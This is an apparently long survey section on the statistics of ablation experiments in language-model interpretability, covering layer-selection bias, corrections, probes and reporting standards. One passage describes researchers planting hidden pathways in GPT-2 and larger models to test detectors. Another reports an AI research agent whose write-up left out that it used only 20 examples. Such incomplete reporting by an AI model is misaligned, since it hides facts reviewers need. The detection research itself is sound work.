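Reporting the distribution of effects over active tokens preserves information that an average loses. A feature that lowers a logit by 0.2 at every active token has the same average effect as one that lowers it by 1.0 at a fifth of its active tokens and has no effect at the rest, but only the second ever has a large effect. Reporting the median, quartiles and number of active tokens would let a reader tell them apart. In the example of the sparse and dense dictionaries, the distribution would also show that the drop from 0.50 to 0.09 comes from 330 extra small effects. However, a distribution does not give a single ranking of features.

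Noël proposes choosing between weighted averages, distributions and context-specific effects by testing which is most stable across dictionaries with the same amount of compute. Until someone runs that test, measuring effects on shared tokens is the best-supported way to compare dictionaries. To estimate how much one feature matters in a body of text, it is better to randomly sample tokens where the feature is active and report the spread alongside the average.

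## What goes wrong when the layer is chosen from the results?

Researchers often ablate at every layer and report the layer with the largest measured effect. On average, that measurement overstates the layer's true effect, because the layer ranked first partly through chance variation in the sample of inputs and only partly through its true effect.

### The largest of 26 noisy averages

Suppose that ablation truly has no average effect at any of a model's 26 layers, and that the measured effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 logits across inputs. With 25 inputs, each layer's average has a standard error of 0.1. The largest of 26 independent normal draws lies 1.98 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the best layer will show an effect of about 0.20 logits. In general,

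expected false effect = c × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation across inputs, n is the number of inputs, and c depends only on the number of layers.

| Layers tried | c | 25 inputs | 100 inputs | 400 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 1.63 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 26 | 1.98 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 80 | 2.43 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Searching 80 layers instead of 12 raises the false effect by 50%, while using four times as many inputs halves it. Often the search covers features as well as layers. Picking the largest effect across 16,384 features at each of 26 layers gives a c of about 4.7, and so a false effect of 0.47 logits with 25 inputs.

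Using more inputs shrinks the false effect but doesn't make it less likely to look significant. If the researcher runs independent tests on 26 layers that have no real effect, each at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁶, or 74%, whether each test uses 25 inputs or 400.

The formula also assumes that every layer is equally noisy. If one null layer has a standard deviation of 2 and the other 25 have 0.5, the noisy layer ranks first about 31% of the time, compared with 4% if all 26 were equally noisy. When it ranks first, its measured effect averages close to 0.5 logits with 25 inputs, even though its true effect is zero. Ranking layers by effect divided by standard error removes this advantage.

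The same problem arises on leaderboards, where many models are scored on the same test and people focus on the top score. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) prove that the top score's inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of test items. For the 26 layers above, their rule for the number of items needed gives about 390 inputs to keep the false effect below 0.05 logits and about 9,800 to keep it below 0.01.

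In their theory, the inflation comes from layers whose true effects are nearly tied for the largest. If one layer's true effect is far above the rest, choosing that layer from the data adds almost no inflation. If five layers are tied far above the rest, c is 1.16, and the chosen layer's measured effect is about 0.12 logits too high with 25 inputs.

### Layers share their inputs

The layers in a real model are not independent. Researchers usually test every layer on the same inputs, and a prompt with an unusually large effect at layer 10 will probably have one at layer 11 too. If every pair of layers has the same correlation ρ, the expected false effect becomes

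c × s × √(1 − ρ) / √n

If the noise in different layers has a correlation of 0.9, the false effect for 26 layers and 25 inputs falls from 0.20 to 0.06 logits, and the chance of at least one false positive falls from 74% to about 16%. The shared part of the noise moves the measured effects at all layers up or down together, so it doesn't change which layer has the largest effect.

Correlation also makes it easier to find the layer with the largest true effect. Suppose two layers have true effects of 0.30 and 0.28. With 400 inputs, the weaker layer has the larger measured effect 4% of the time if the correlation is 0.9, and 29% of the time if there is no correlation. A researcher who draws fresh inputs for each layer loses this benefit.

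Neighbouring layers are probably more alike than distant ones, so noise can raise the measured effect at several neighbours at once. The layers in a broad peak therefore do not provide independent evidence, and the peak is weaker confirmation than it seems, even though it looks more convincing than a single spike.

### Correcting for the number of layers

The Bonferroni correction works for layers as it does for features. With 26 layers, the significance threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0019. For confidence intervals that hold at all 26 layers together, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 3.10, so keeping the same width requires about 2.5 times as many inputs. The correction is valid however correlated the layers are, but it is stricter than necessary when they are highly correlated.

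A max-statistic test adjusts for the correlation. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, applied one to Mistral-7B, a 32-layer model that had to predict how different demographic groups answer survey questions. Robbani replaced the activations for one group with those for another, in all attention heads of one layer at a time, and measured whether the prediction moved towards the second group's real answers. There were 12 pairs of groups for each type of demographic attribute, with 20 questions per pair. The test works as follows:

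1. Calculate each pair's average effect at every layer, then a t-statistic (the average divided by its standard error) for each layer, and record the largest.
2. For some of the pairs, reverse the sign of the effects at all layers at once. If there is no real effect, positive and negative signs are equally likely.
3. Recalculate all the t-statistics and record the largest again.
4. Repeat for every combination of signs, of which 12 pairs allow 4,096. The p-value is the share of combinations whose largest t-statistic is at least as large as the original.

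Reversing a pair's whole profile preserves the correlation between layers, so the test compares the best layer in the real data with the best layer that noise would produce.

For groups defined by race and political ideology, layer 11 had the largest effect. The p-value depended heavily on how Robbani counted the data and chose the layer:

| Analysis | p-value |
|---|---|
| 240 questions treated as independent, best of 32 layers | 0.0005 |
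| 12 pairs, best of 32 layers | 0.066 |
| 12 pairs, layer 11 fixed in advance | 0.0020 |

Treating questions from the same pair as independent would have made an inconclusive result look strong. Of the six attribute types, four had a significant layer when Robbani counted questions, but none did when he counted pairs. The chosen layer also changed for four of the six.

The last two rows use the same data and the same layer. Correcting for the search over 32 layers made the p-value about 33 times as large, so the max-statistic test was no less conservative here than Bonferroni would have been.

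### Fixing the layer in advance

Robbani could use the value of 0.0020 because he had chosen layer 11 before running the sweep, based on a separate analysis of how the model's activations represent the groups. That analysis used the same model and groups but did not use the effects of replacing activations. The result also remains significant after correction for the 12 fixed-layer tests in the paper.

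Choosing the layer from the results can easily remove this protection, as layer 1 shows. An early sweep on three attribute types suggested that layer 1 might matter. One of these types then had a p-value of 0.016 at that layer, but the test reused the sweep's data. For three new types, the p-values were 0.77, 0.12 and 0.033, and none is significant after correction.

A layer fixed in advance can be a poor choice. If the effect is at layer 20 and the researcher tests layer 11, the estimate will be unbiased for layer 11 but will miss the effect. A layer chosen from an earlier paper may have stood out there by chance, although that chance does not bias the new measurement.

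### Choosing on one half and measuring on the other

The researcher can instead compare all layers on one part of the data and measure the effect only at the selected layer on the rest. Splitting 400 inputs in half this way removes the selection bias but raises the standard error of the final estimate from 0.025 to 0.035. The halves must not share templates or source texts, because chance variation that favors a layer in one half would then also favor it on similar inputs in the other.

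*Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026) chose layer 19 on validation data and fixed it before running the test. The paper also shows the full curve across layers, which has a broad plateau from about layer 16 to layer 23, so the exact choice within that range matters little.

The best result from a search can shrink on new data, as it did in Robbani's study. In the analysis that led him to layer 11, he searched 1,024 attention heads for the one whose activations best matched real differences in opinion. On held-out data, the best correlation fell from 0.74 to between 0.59 and 0.63 for groups defined by age and party, and from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32 for groups defined by race and religion. The weaker correlation lost a larger share of its value, as expected when more of the maximum comes from noise.

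In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) combines held-out data with controls matched by layer. GPT-2 small had to continue a repeated list of four words. Huang split 200 prompts in half, zeroed each of the model's 144 heads on the first half, and picked the five whose ablation most lowered the log-probability of the right word. On the second half, their ablation lowered it by an average of 0.412 nats (95% confidence interval 0.353 to 0.474).

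Random sets of five heads lowered it by 0.029 nats on average. Four of the selected heads are in the first two layers, where removing almost any head might do more damage, so Huang also drew random sets with the same number of heads from each layer, which lowered it by 0.051 nats on average. None of the 1,000 sets of either kind had as large an effect as the selected heads. The ranking of all 144 heads was also nearly the same on both halves (a correlation of 0.974), so chance had little effect on which heads were selected.

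The results did not support the claim that these heads serve this task in particular. Ablating them also lowered the log-probability of correct answers to arithmetic problems, by about 0.27 nats. The difference between the tasks, 0.139, was larger than for most random sets of heads (p = 0.078). When Huang repeated the study with 500 prompts, after committing to report the result, the difference shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). In the smaller model DistilGPT2, the difference was clear (p = 0.001).

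Splitting a small set of inputs leaves even fewer for choosing the layer and for estimating its effect. Xu and colleagues instead estimate the inflation by resampling. To adapt their method to layers, one would draw a smaller sample of m inputs from the n available, pick the best layer in that sample, and subtract that layer's average over all n inputs from its average in the sample. Averaging this excess over many draws and multiplying by √(m/n) estimates the inflation in the full data.

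The smaller sample is necessary when layers are nearly tied. In a full-size resample, the chance gaps between layers in the original data would be about as large as the new noise, so the layer that won by chance would keep winning and the inflation would be underestimated. When Xu and colleagues checked the correction on leaderboards using held-out items, it reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 to 0.73 percentage points. Their proof requires bounded scores, so it covers flip rates but not logit changes.

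### Reporting every layer

Reporting the effect at every layer lets readers see whether the best layer stands out. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) does this for several Qwen3 models, with a 95% interval at each layer. The researchers patched the last word of a line of verse to see whether it changed the rhyme that followed. The peak effect was 0.48 (0.25 to 0.72) in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.74 (0.55 to 0.93) in the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters. In the two smallest models, the interval nearly reached zero even at the peak.

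Each interval is valid for a layer chosen beforehand, but the peak layer was chosen because its result was the highest. Its interval is therefore too high on average, and it is too narrow for an interval meant to cover all layers. The study used only five pairs of words, so these errors could be large enough to matter.

A profile also depends on what it is compared with. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) re-examines a method that had reported heads linked to social bias mainly in late layers. It tests eight combinations of model, comparison reference and labelling, and finds no late concentration in any of them. In seven, the heads were in earlier layers than chance would predict. The measurements were repeatable (reliability above 0.95), so a larger sample would not have resolved the disagreement.

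### When a stricter threshold helps a claim

Correction for many layers can work in the wrong direction if a claim requires a result *not* to be significant. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, looked for dictionary features that detect ungrammatical sentences. They tested 13 kinds of grammatical error in six models, using dictionaries at four depths in each. They zeroed the features that were more active on ungrammatical sentences and compared the results with zeroing random features. A true detector had to meet three criteria:

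- Removing it makes ungrammatical sentences more likely, and by more than the control does.
- Removing it barely changes grammatical sentences: the average log-likelihood changes by less than 0.05, and the change does not differ significantly from the control's.
- Removing it helps ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones, and by more than the control does.

Hardy and Padó used a threshold of 0.00025, which they describe as corrected for the number of layers. It equals 0.001 divided by four, so it probably corrects for the four depths but not for the 13 kinds of error.

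The stricter threshold makes false positives less likely on the first and third criteria, but it makes the second easier to pass because fewer differences reach significance. A smaller probe set also makes the second criterion easier to pass, and a larger one makes it harder. In GPT-2 small, removing the candidate features for irregular word forms changed grammatical sentences by 0.016 on average, compared with 0.029 for the control. Both changes are well within the tolerance of 0.05, but the features failed because the difference was significant. An equivalence test checks whether the whole confidence interval lies within the tolerance, so more data would make passing easier when the true difference is small.

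The main count includes a kind of error if it meets the criteria on at least one layer, so each claim has four chances to pass. Even so, only one kind of error met all three criteria with significant results, and only in GPT-2 small. Searching over layers tends to increase the number of successes, so it can't easily explain this mostly negative result.

For each kind of error in GPT-2 small, a second analysis picks the layer that meets the most criteria, but none of these layers meets all three. Hardy and Padó attribute the difference from the first analysis to how they chose the layers. That can't be the whole explanation, because this rule would always pick a layer that met all three criteria if there were one, so another setting must have differed too.

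### The layer that reads best

Many studies avoid searching over ablation effects by training a linear probe at each layer and ablating where it is most accurate. This keeps the choice separate from the effects, but the most readable layer may not be the one where ablation does most damage. *Refit the Probe*, which the discussion of depth cited for its small four-layer models, also tests this in pretrained models. Its author, Yuhang Jiang, fine-tuned three of them to track how deeply brackets are nested, then removed the linear probe's direction at each layer in turn. The losses below are shares of the model's accuracy above chance, averaged over four training runs with different random seeds:

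| Model | Most accurate linear probe | Loss there | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Layer 11 | 18.6% | 30.2% at layer 7 |
| Pythia-410M | Layer 22 | 3.8% | 21.2% at layer 9 |
| Mamba-130M | Layer 23 | 0.7% | 46.3% at layer 19 |

Jiang's conclusion that the two layers differ in every pretrained model tested holds only for the bracket task. On two other tasks, parity (tracking whether a count is odd or even) and combining permutations, both peaks in Pythia-160M were at layer 11. In Mamba-130M, no layer's loss on those tasks clearly exceeded the loss from removing a random direction.

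Each model's largest loss was also picked as the maximum across 12 or 24 layers, using only four seeds. If we treat the two figures for each model as independent, they differ by 4.6 standard errors in Mamba-130M, but by 1.2 in Pythia-160M and 1.5 in Pythia-410M. The evidence that ablation does the most damage at a different layer is therefore strong for Mamba and weak for either Pythia model alone.

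### Ties at the top

When linear probes are almost perfect at many layers, the choice of "best" layer depends on tiny differences in accuracy. In Jiang's four-layer Mamba models, probe accuracy on the bracket task reached exactly 100% at several layers. Two seeds ended up with layer 2, where ablation did the damage described earlier, and two with layer 3, where it did none. Averaging the four losses would suggest that the models differed, but Jiang had ablated them at different layers.

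Jiang solves this by choosing the earliest layer whose accuracy is within 0.5 percentage points of the best. In Pythia-160M, this rule picks a layer between 6 and 10 on the bracket task, depending on the seed, instead of layer 11. Layer 7, where ablation did the most damage, falls inside that range, so the gap between the accuracy peak and the damage peak partly depends on how the researcher breaks ties. In Mamba-130M, the rule picks layers 20 to 23, all after the layer where ablation did the most damage.

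*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) found such ties in GPT-2 small and BERT, where linear probes on one kind of data were almost perfect at every depth. On harder data, the best layer varied with the model and the type of bias, and was layer 1 or 2 in five of eight cases. *BLADE* (2026) describes a similar problem in choosing four layers from which to judge whether a model has reasoned long enough. Across ten runs on Qwen3-8B, pairs of selections had an average overlap (Jaccard index) of 0.12, compared with about 0.07 for random choices from the model's 36 layers. Performance barely changed between runs, so many sets of layers worked about equally well.

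Measuring an ablation's effect by accuracy can also produce ties. GPT-2 small answered none of Huang's arithmetic problems correctly, so no ablation could lower its accuracy, and every head or layer would tie with a drop of zero. On the word-copying task, it was right 99.5% of the time, and an ablation could greatly lower its confidence without changing an answer. The log-probability of the right answer still distinguished between heads in both cases.

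### Removing one direction leaves the information in place

When a layer is chosen with a linear probe, people often take a large loss after ablation as evidence that the model needed the information the probe found, and a small loss as evidence that it didn't. Both conclusions are valid only if the ablation removed that information. Jiang checked this by training a new linear probe on the ablated activations.

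The new linear probe was about as accurate as the old one. Accuracy stayed at 100% for a transformer on the bracket task and went from 98.7% to 98.8% for Mamba on parity. In 58 of 60 combinations of task, model and seed, accuracy was within two percentage points of the original.

The reason is that an activation can store the same information more than once. Suppose it stores the value y in two coordinates, (y, y), and the linear probe reads only the first. Removing that coordinate leaves (0, y), and a new linear probe can still read y from the second. The model's accuracy collapses if it reads the first coordinate and doesn't change if it reads the second, although the information is still present in both cases. The drop in accuracy therefore measures how much the model relies on one direction, not whether it could do the task without the information.

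Iterative nullspace projection removes much more. The researcher trains a linear probe, removes its direction from the activations, trains another probe on what is left, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than chance. The researcher then removes the subspace spanned by all these directions while the model runs. Removing many directions can do damage whatever they represent, so Jiang compared each result with the effect of removing a random subspace of the same size.

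In the four-layer models, single-direction ablation had cost at most 4.9% on parity and permutations, according to the paper's main text. Removing the full subspace cost 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and model, against at most 4% for random subspaces. An appendix gives larger single-direction losses on parity, of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, so the contrast may be less extreme than the main text suggests. These were the results in the pretrained models:

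| Task and model | Loss, linear-probe subspace | Loss, random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Parity, Pythia-160M | 71% | 2% |
| Parity, Mamba-130M | 89% | 1% |
| Brackets, Pythia-160M | 92% | 42% |
| Brackets, Mamba-130M | 71% | 10% |

The random control is especially important in the third row. Jiang removed up to 256 of the layer's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random cut the model's accuracy above chance by almost half. The controls match the number of directions removed but not how much the activations vary along them, so they may still understate the damage from removing an unrelated subspace.

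The erasure was also incomplete in 12 of the 16 pretrained runs, where linear probes stayed above chance even at the limit of 256 directions. In those runs, the model could still use whatever information remained, so a complete erasure might have reduced performance more. By contrast, one four-layer Mamba model performed no worse on parity even after a successful erasure, perhaps because it stores the information in a form that linear probes can't read.

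Jiang did not run this erasure at every layer, so the results don't show which layer the models depend on most. A fair comparison would remove the same number of directions at each layer and subtract the damage from removing random directions there, since that damage also varies with depth.

### Which tensor is "layer 12"?

Two programs can return different vectors under the same layer number. In the software Jiang used, a Mamba block returns its own output and the residual stream separately, and the stream does not yet include that output. Someone who saves only the returned stream gets the stream from before the block's output was added. This differed from the full stream by 31% of the stream's length in the middle of the model and by over 90% at either end.

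Pythia's software records the stream before each block, then adds a final entry after the last normalisation. That entry is therefore the normalised output of the last block, not the output itself. A researcher who trains a linear probe on it and ablates the block's output is ablating a different vector from the one the probe was trained on.

This mistake changed one of Jiang's conclusions. An earlier analysis suggested that ablation did little damage at any layer of pretrained Mamba, but Jiang had ablated a different vector from the one the linear probe was trained on. When Jiang used the same vector for both, the loss at layer 19 was 46.3%.

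Huang found a similar error in existing code for ablating attention heads. The code zeroed a slice of the attention block's output after the block had mixed its heads together, so it did not remove any single head. The effects it measured had almost no correlation (0.057) with those from the correct ablation, and the two methods shared none of their top five heads. Adding prompts would have made the wrong ranking more stable without correcting it.

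### Finding a fact and editing it

People sometimes choose a layer using one measurement and then intervene there with a different method. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that this can fail. They applied causal tracing, a form of activation patching that corrupts the prompt with noise, to 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 28-layer model. They restored a few layers at a time. They then edited the weights of one layer at a time to make the model give a false answer.

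Editing generally worked no better where the tracing effect was larger, though it should have if tracing located the stored fact. At layer 6, the standard layer for such edits, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

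Choosing the layer takes less care than the first percentage suggests. Average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the rest. Success varied little among the other layers, so tracing had little to predict there. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, for which the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. A version of tracing that zeroed activations instead of restoring them gave the same result.

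A successful edit is also weak evidence that the researcher chose the right part of the model. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, trained edits to make a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful. Edits to 16 attention heads chosen with linear probes worked about as well as retraining the model's attention layers, but so did edits to 16 random heads. Of 24 random heads edited one at a time, five worked equally well, and linear probes had not been especially accurate on any of them. With a simpler edit, the chosen heads had looked clearly better than the random ones. A comparison between layers can mislead in the same way if the intervention suits one layer better than another.

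### Varying the layer and the probe set together

There appears to be no published study that varies the ablation layer and the number of inputs together for the same features. Existing work supports each half of the argument separately, so the figures of 0.20 and 0.05 logits for 26 layers come from statistical theory and not from measurements on a model. A crossed design could test them:

1. Choose a feature whose direction persists through many layers, and collect 6,400 independent texts on which it is active.
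2. Run each text once without ablation and once with the feature ablated at each of 26 layers, using the same position and readout throughout. This takes 172,800 runs.
3. Draw many random samples of 25, 100, 400 and 1,600 texts from the stored results. This requires no further runs.
4. In each sample, find the layer with the largest average effect. Compare that average with the same layer's average on the texts outside the sample. The mean difference is the selection bias.
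5. Record how often each layer wins at each sample size.
6. Repeat the procedure with random directions of matched size, to see what the same search finds when there is no feature.

The stored results also allow the researcher to split each effect into parts:

effect = overall average + layer + text + layer × text

Only the "layer × text" part can change which layer is chosen, because the "text" part raises or lowers a text's effect equally at every layer. If the total standard deviation across texts is 0.5 and the correlation between layers is 0.9, the "layer × text" part has a standard deviation of 0.16. For 26 null layers, the formula then predicts a false effect of 0.06 logits with 25 texts and 0.016 logits with 400.

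Repeating the experiment on a second kind of text would show whether the winning layer depends on the kind of text. If layer 8 consistently wins on news articles and layer 17 on computer code, even with 1,600 texts of each, sampling error can't explain the difference.

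## What must a reproducible report contain?

Readers can check a published ablation effect by rerunning the original code on the same data, repeating the measurement on new inputs, or testing whether the conclusion holds under other defensible choices, such as a different dictionary or replacement value. Each check needs different information, and a result can pass one and fail the others.

### Rerunning, repeating and varying

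Rerunning an experiment requires the code, the exact model and dictionary files, the list of inputs, the random seeds and the software versions. The rerun should give the same number apart from rounding. It can expose missing files and undocumented steps, but it also repeats any mistake in the code. For example, the faulty head-ablation code that Huang found would return the same wrong ranking every time.

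A report must describe the inputs and the ablation well enough for another group to draw more inputs of the same kind and ablate the feature in the same way. The new estimate will differ from the old one by chance. Suppose a paper reports an effect of 0.30 logits with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.35. A repeat with the same number of new inputs also has sampling error, so the two estimates will differ by up to 0.07 in 95% of repeats. The new estimate will fall inside the published interval only 83% of the time, so anyone who treated falling outside it as a failure to replicate would wrongly reject about one sound repeat in six.

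A report needs to state which choices the researchers made and exactly what they concluded, so that readers can test whether the conclusions hold under other defensible choices. Suppose a feature's measured effect is 0.30 logits with one dictionary and 0.15 with a second, while random controls give 0.02 with both. The second result supports the conclusion that the feature matters more than a random one, but not that its effect is 0.30 logits.

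### How exact can a rerun be?

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tried to make reruns match byte for byte. Bal's tool, sae-causal-audit, tests whether dictionary features that point in the right direction also have causal effects. The main test case, a tiny artificial model with 32 known features, takes about three minutes to train and audit on an ordinary processor. After each run, the tool compares a checksum of the result files, a short code that changes if any character changes.

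The first attempt failed because the files included the running time. Later runs differed because the training software added numbers in an order that varied between runs. A computer rounds after each addition, so a different order can change the last digit. Bal fixed this by running the software on one thread with a simpler version of the training algorithm.

The one remaining difference is that the Windows and Linux versions of the same PyTorch release, which are compiled separately, round differently. No setting can change this. Bal therefore guarantees identical files only in one fixed Linux set-up. On other systems, it guarantees that numbers agree to within one part in 10,000 and that sensitive counts differ by at most one.

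Counts need their own tolerance because rounding can push a borderline case over a cut-off. In a deliberately poor dictionary, Bal counted a known feature as recovered if some dictionary direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. On Linux, the dictionary recovered 18 features, three of which never fired when the known feature was present. On Windows, the numbers were 19 and four, although all the continuous measurements agreed to four decimal places.

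A much larger change in the same project probably happened because some other setting also changed. Before Bal made the pipeline deterministic, this type of dictionary recovered about 11% of the 22 features that the model represents well. Afterwards it recovered 18 of them, or 82%. Bal attributes the changed counts to the new deterministic settings, which led training to different weights. But different rounding should matter about as much as a different random seed, and the original share varied by only about 6 percentage points across three seeds.

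Hardware had a large effect in one experiment in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026). They added hidden pathways to GPT-2 small and three larger models. The pathways are inactive on the test prompts, but an intervention can activate them and produce the expected answer in a way the model normally wouldn't. Liu and Chen then scored several methods for detecting such cases by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

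One GPT-2 configuration was rerun with the same code and seed on a different graphics processor. Among interventions that produced the expected answer, one detector's score fell from 0.72 to 0.51, and the number that succeeded only because of a hidden pathway fell from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853. When all interventions were scored, including unsuccessful ones, no detector's score changed by more than 0.05.

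Liu and Chen attribute the differences to a matrix decomposition and to the optimisation that searches for directions to intervene on. These steps can amplify tiny rounding differences, so the interventions tested on the two processors were probably partly different. Subtracting a feature from a fixed, downloaded dictionary involves no such fitting, so hardware should usually change its average effect much less. The 0.21 figure is also the largest change in a single configuration, so it is not a typical error for ablation studies.

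Even on a single machine, setting a seed may not make a result reproducible. Noël used to draw the random numbers for all his bootstrap intervals from one shared generator, so adding an unrelated calculation early in the program changed the later intervals. He now gives each interval its own seed. When he retrained his dictionaries with the same seed, the shares of variance stayed within 1.8 percentage points, but the results were not identical.

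### Which details should a paper report?

Noël proposes that anyone reporting an ablation effect should:

- state the token positions and how many of them they measured per feature;
- report the effect per unit of edit length;
- exclude special tokens from pooled statistics, and check that the dictionary's explained variance has the expected value;
- report the range of results across defensible ways of training the dictionary.

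The explained-variance check takes little time and can catch other mistakes, such as loading a dictionary for the wrong layer. It is safer to report the raw effect together with the edit length.

Noël also checked whether five well-known papers state the position of their ablations. He concludes that none does, but his own table lists a single hand-picked token for one of them, Templeton and colleagues' study of Claude 3 Sonnet. The table lists no position for Noël's closest predecessor, Cho and colleagues, although they averaged over all positions where a feature was active. The other three papers state no position in the sections he reviewed. He stresses that the audit covers what the papers report, not what the researchers did, and that an early draft of his own paper had the same omission.

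Méloux and colleagues focus more on how stable a result is. They recommend repeating the analysis on at least 100 bootstrap samples of the inputs and reporting how much the resulting circuits overlap. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap (Jaccard index) is at least 0.8. Their own circuits averaged 0.56 in the bootstrap test.

The same test can apply to a list of important features. For two lists of equal length, an overlap of 0.8 means sharing about 89% of their members. Two top-ten lists must share at least nine features to pass, while two top-five lists must be identical. Near-ties between features can also make a list fail, so the test is a poor measure of a single feature's effect, and a confidence interval is more useful for that.

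Méloux and colleagues also recommend varying the method and the strength of the intervention. In GPT-2 small, they corrupted prompts with noise at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5. The overlap between circuits varied most at a strength of about 0.2, so a study that used only that strength could make the circuits look unusually unstable.

### Which assumptions should a paper state?

A complete description of an ablation still leaves open what the result means. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that a paper should also state its identification assumptions, the conditions under which the measured change supports the causal claim. They ask researchers to:

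1. say in the abstract whether the claim is causal;
2. name the strategy that is supposed to establish it;
3. list the assumptions;
4. test at least one of them;
5. explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

The claim that a model uses a feature to predict month names assumes that the edit doesn't simply confuse the later layers. Removing other features with edits of equal length would test this. The claim also assumes that the dictionary's feature corresponds to a single unit in the model rather than an arbitrary mixture of several. Lin and Liu cite an experiment by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger dictionary were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. Results like this are hard to reconcile with the idea that each dictionary's features are the model's true units.

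Lin and Liu's evidence that papers omit such assumptions is limited. One person coded ten papers and found that none had a dedicated section on assumptions. Six discussed assumptions in part, and four did not state any explicitly. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and say that this sample can't show how common the problem is.

In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. But they coded from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have seen such a section in the main text. They also agreed on whether the assumptions were disclosed for only 57% of the papers, little better than chance (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The proposal doesn't depend on these counts, because readers need the assumptions to judge a causal claim however many papers omit them.

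### Who checks the report?

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, propose a process for developing standards and deliberately don't give a final list. They want an online platform where researchers can post replications, failed attempts and criticisms that are too small for a paper, and turn the lessons into revisable guidelines. They motivate the proposal with two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right but that their methods made them hard to compare.

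Lan and colleagues point to precedents in other fields, such as the minimum reporting rules for gene-expression experiments. These precedents show that researchers can agree on such rules, but not how much the rules made results more reliable. Lan and colleagues also acknowledge that a platform would need people to keep using it.

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Story is Not the Science* that reviewers should run the code as well as read the paper. They built an AI agent called MechEvalAgent to do this and tried it on 30 projects. AI research agents produced 20 of these, ten replications and ten open-ended studies, and the other ten were repositories written by people. MechEvalAgent checks whether the claims match the evidence, whether the code runs and gives the same results, and whether the findings carry over to new models, inputs or tasks.

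More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, but this does not mean that 90% of the main results were wrong. Two thirds of the projects came from AI agents, a project failed a check if any of three runs failed it, and the checks included minor faults such as copied blocks of code. But some failures were serious. One human-written repository, for example, lacked the code for two analyses in its paper.

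In one project, an AI agent claimed a correlation of 0.66 between two sets of logits, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the project's report didn't mention. If this was a single correlation across 20 independent examples, its 95% interval would run from about 0.31 to 0.85, so the difference of 0.06 could easily be chance. A statement of the sample size and the interval would have made the discrepancy unsurprising. (Taking the first 20 instead of a random 20 could still have biased the result.)

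MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers found, plus 51 that they had missed. Agreement with the reviewers was above 80% for the full system, but only about 45% on average for versions that couldn't see or run the code. The three reviewers co-wrote the study, and each project had only one reviewer, so the comparison is not fully independent. Still, the result supports publishing code that runs, because many problems can't be found from the text alone.

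### A filled-in report for one feature

In the invented example below, a feature is supposed to raise the probability a model assigns to a month name after a day number, as in "on 14 March". The feature comes from one of 26 dictionaries, one per layer.

| Entry | What the report states |
|---|---|
| Claim | In news articles, removing this feature lowers the log-probability of the right month more than removing other features does |
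| Main assumption | The edit does not damage the prediction merely by being large; controls of equal length test this |
| Model and dictionary | Exact file versions; explained variance of 0.86 without the first token, equal to the published value |
| Hook point | Residual stream after block 12 has added its output, counting blocks from 0 |
| Removal and baseline | h′ = h − a_f d_f, with the reconstruction error left in place; compared with the clean run |
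| Edit size | Average length 9, or 6% of the stream's length |
| Position | The last token of the day number, for both the edit and the readout |
| Readout | Drop in the natural log-probability of the month that follows |
| Probe set | 2,000 random articles from a named collection, with one randomly chosen date from each |
| Firing inputs | 1,240 of 2,000 (62%) |
| Effect where the feature fires | Mean 0.31 nats, 95% interval 0.28 to 0.34; standard deviation 0.62; median 0.12 |
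| Effect over all 2,000 dates | Mean 0.19 nats, 95% interval 0.17 to 0.21 |
| Controls | 99 random features, each measured on 200 dates where it fires, with edits scaled to length 9; mean 0.04, largest 0.19; p = 0.01 |
| Layer profile | Matching features at layers 9 to 16: 0.12, 0.20, 0.27, 0.33, 0.30, 0.26, 0.18, 0.09, each ±0.08 |
| Choice of feature and layer | Feature chosen by its label before any ablation; layer chosen as the largest of the eight effects on 400 separate articles |
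| Other choices | 0.24 with a second dictionary at the same tokens; 0.26 with reconstruction-only ablation; 0.18 on legal contracts |
| Seeds and code | Seeds for sampling and controls, software versions, processor, code, and a file with the effect on every input |

Some of these entries come from published proposals. Others follow from the statistics of averages and searches, or help define what the researchers measured.

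| Entry | Misreading it prevents | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and assumption | Taking a change in output as proof of a particular mechanism | Lin and Liu |
| Model and dictionary | Blaming the feature for a loading error | Noël |
| Hook point | Ablating before the block when the original edit came after it | Definition |
| Removal and baseline | Counting the dictionary's error as part of the feature's effect | Definition |
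| Edit size | Mistaking a large edit for a sensitive direction | Noël |
| Position | Comparing two dictionaries at different tokens | Noël |
| Readout | Comparing nats with logits or accuracy | Definition |
| Probe set | Applying a result from news articles to all text | Statistics |
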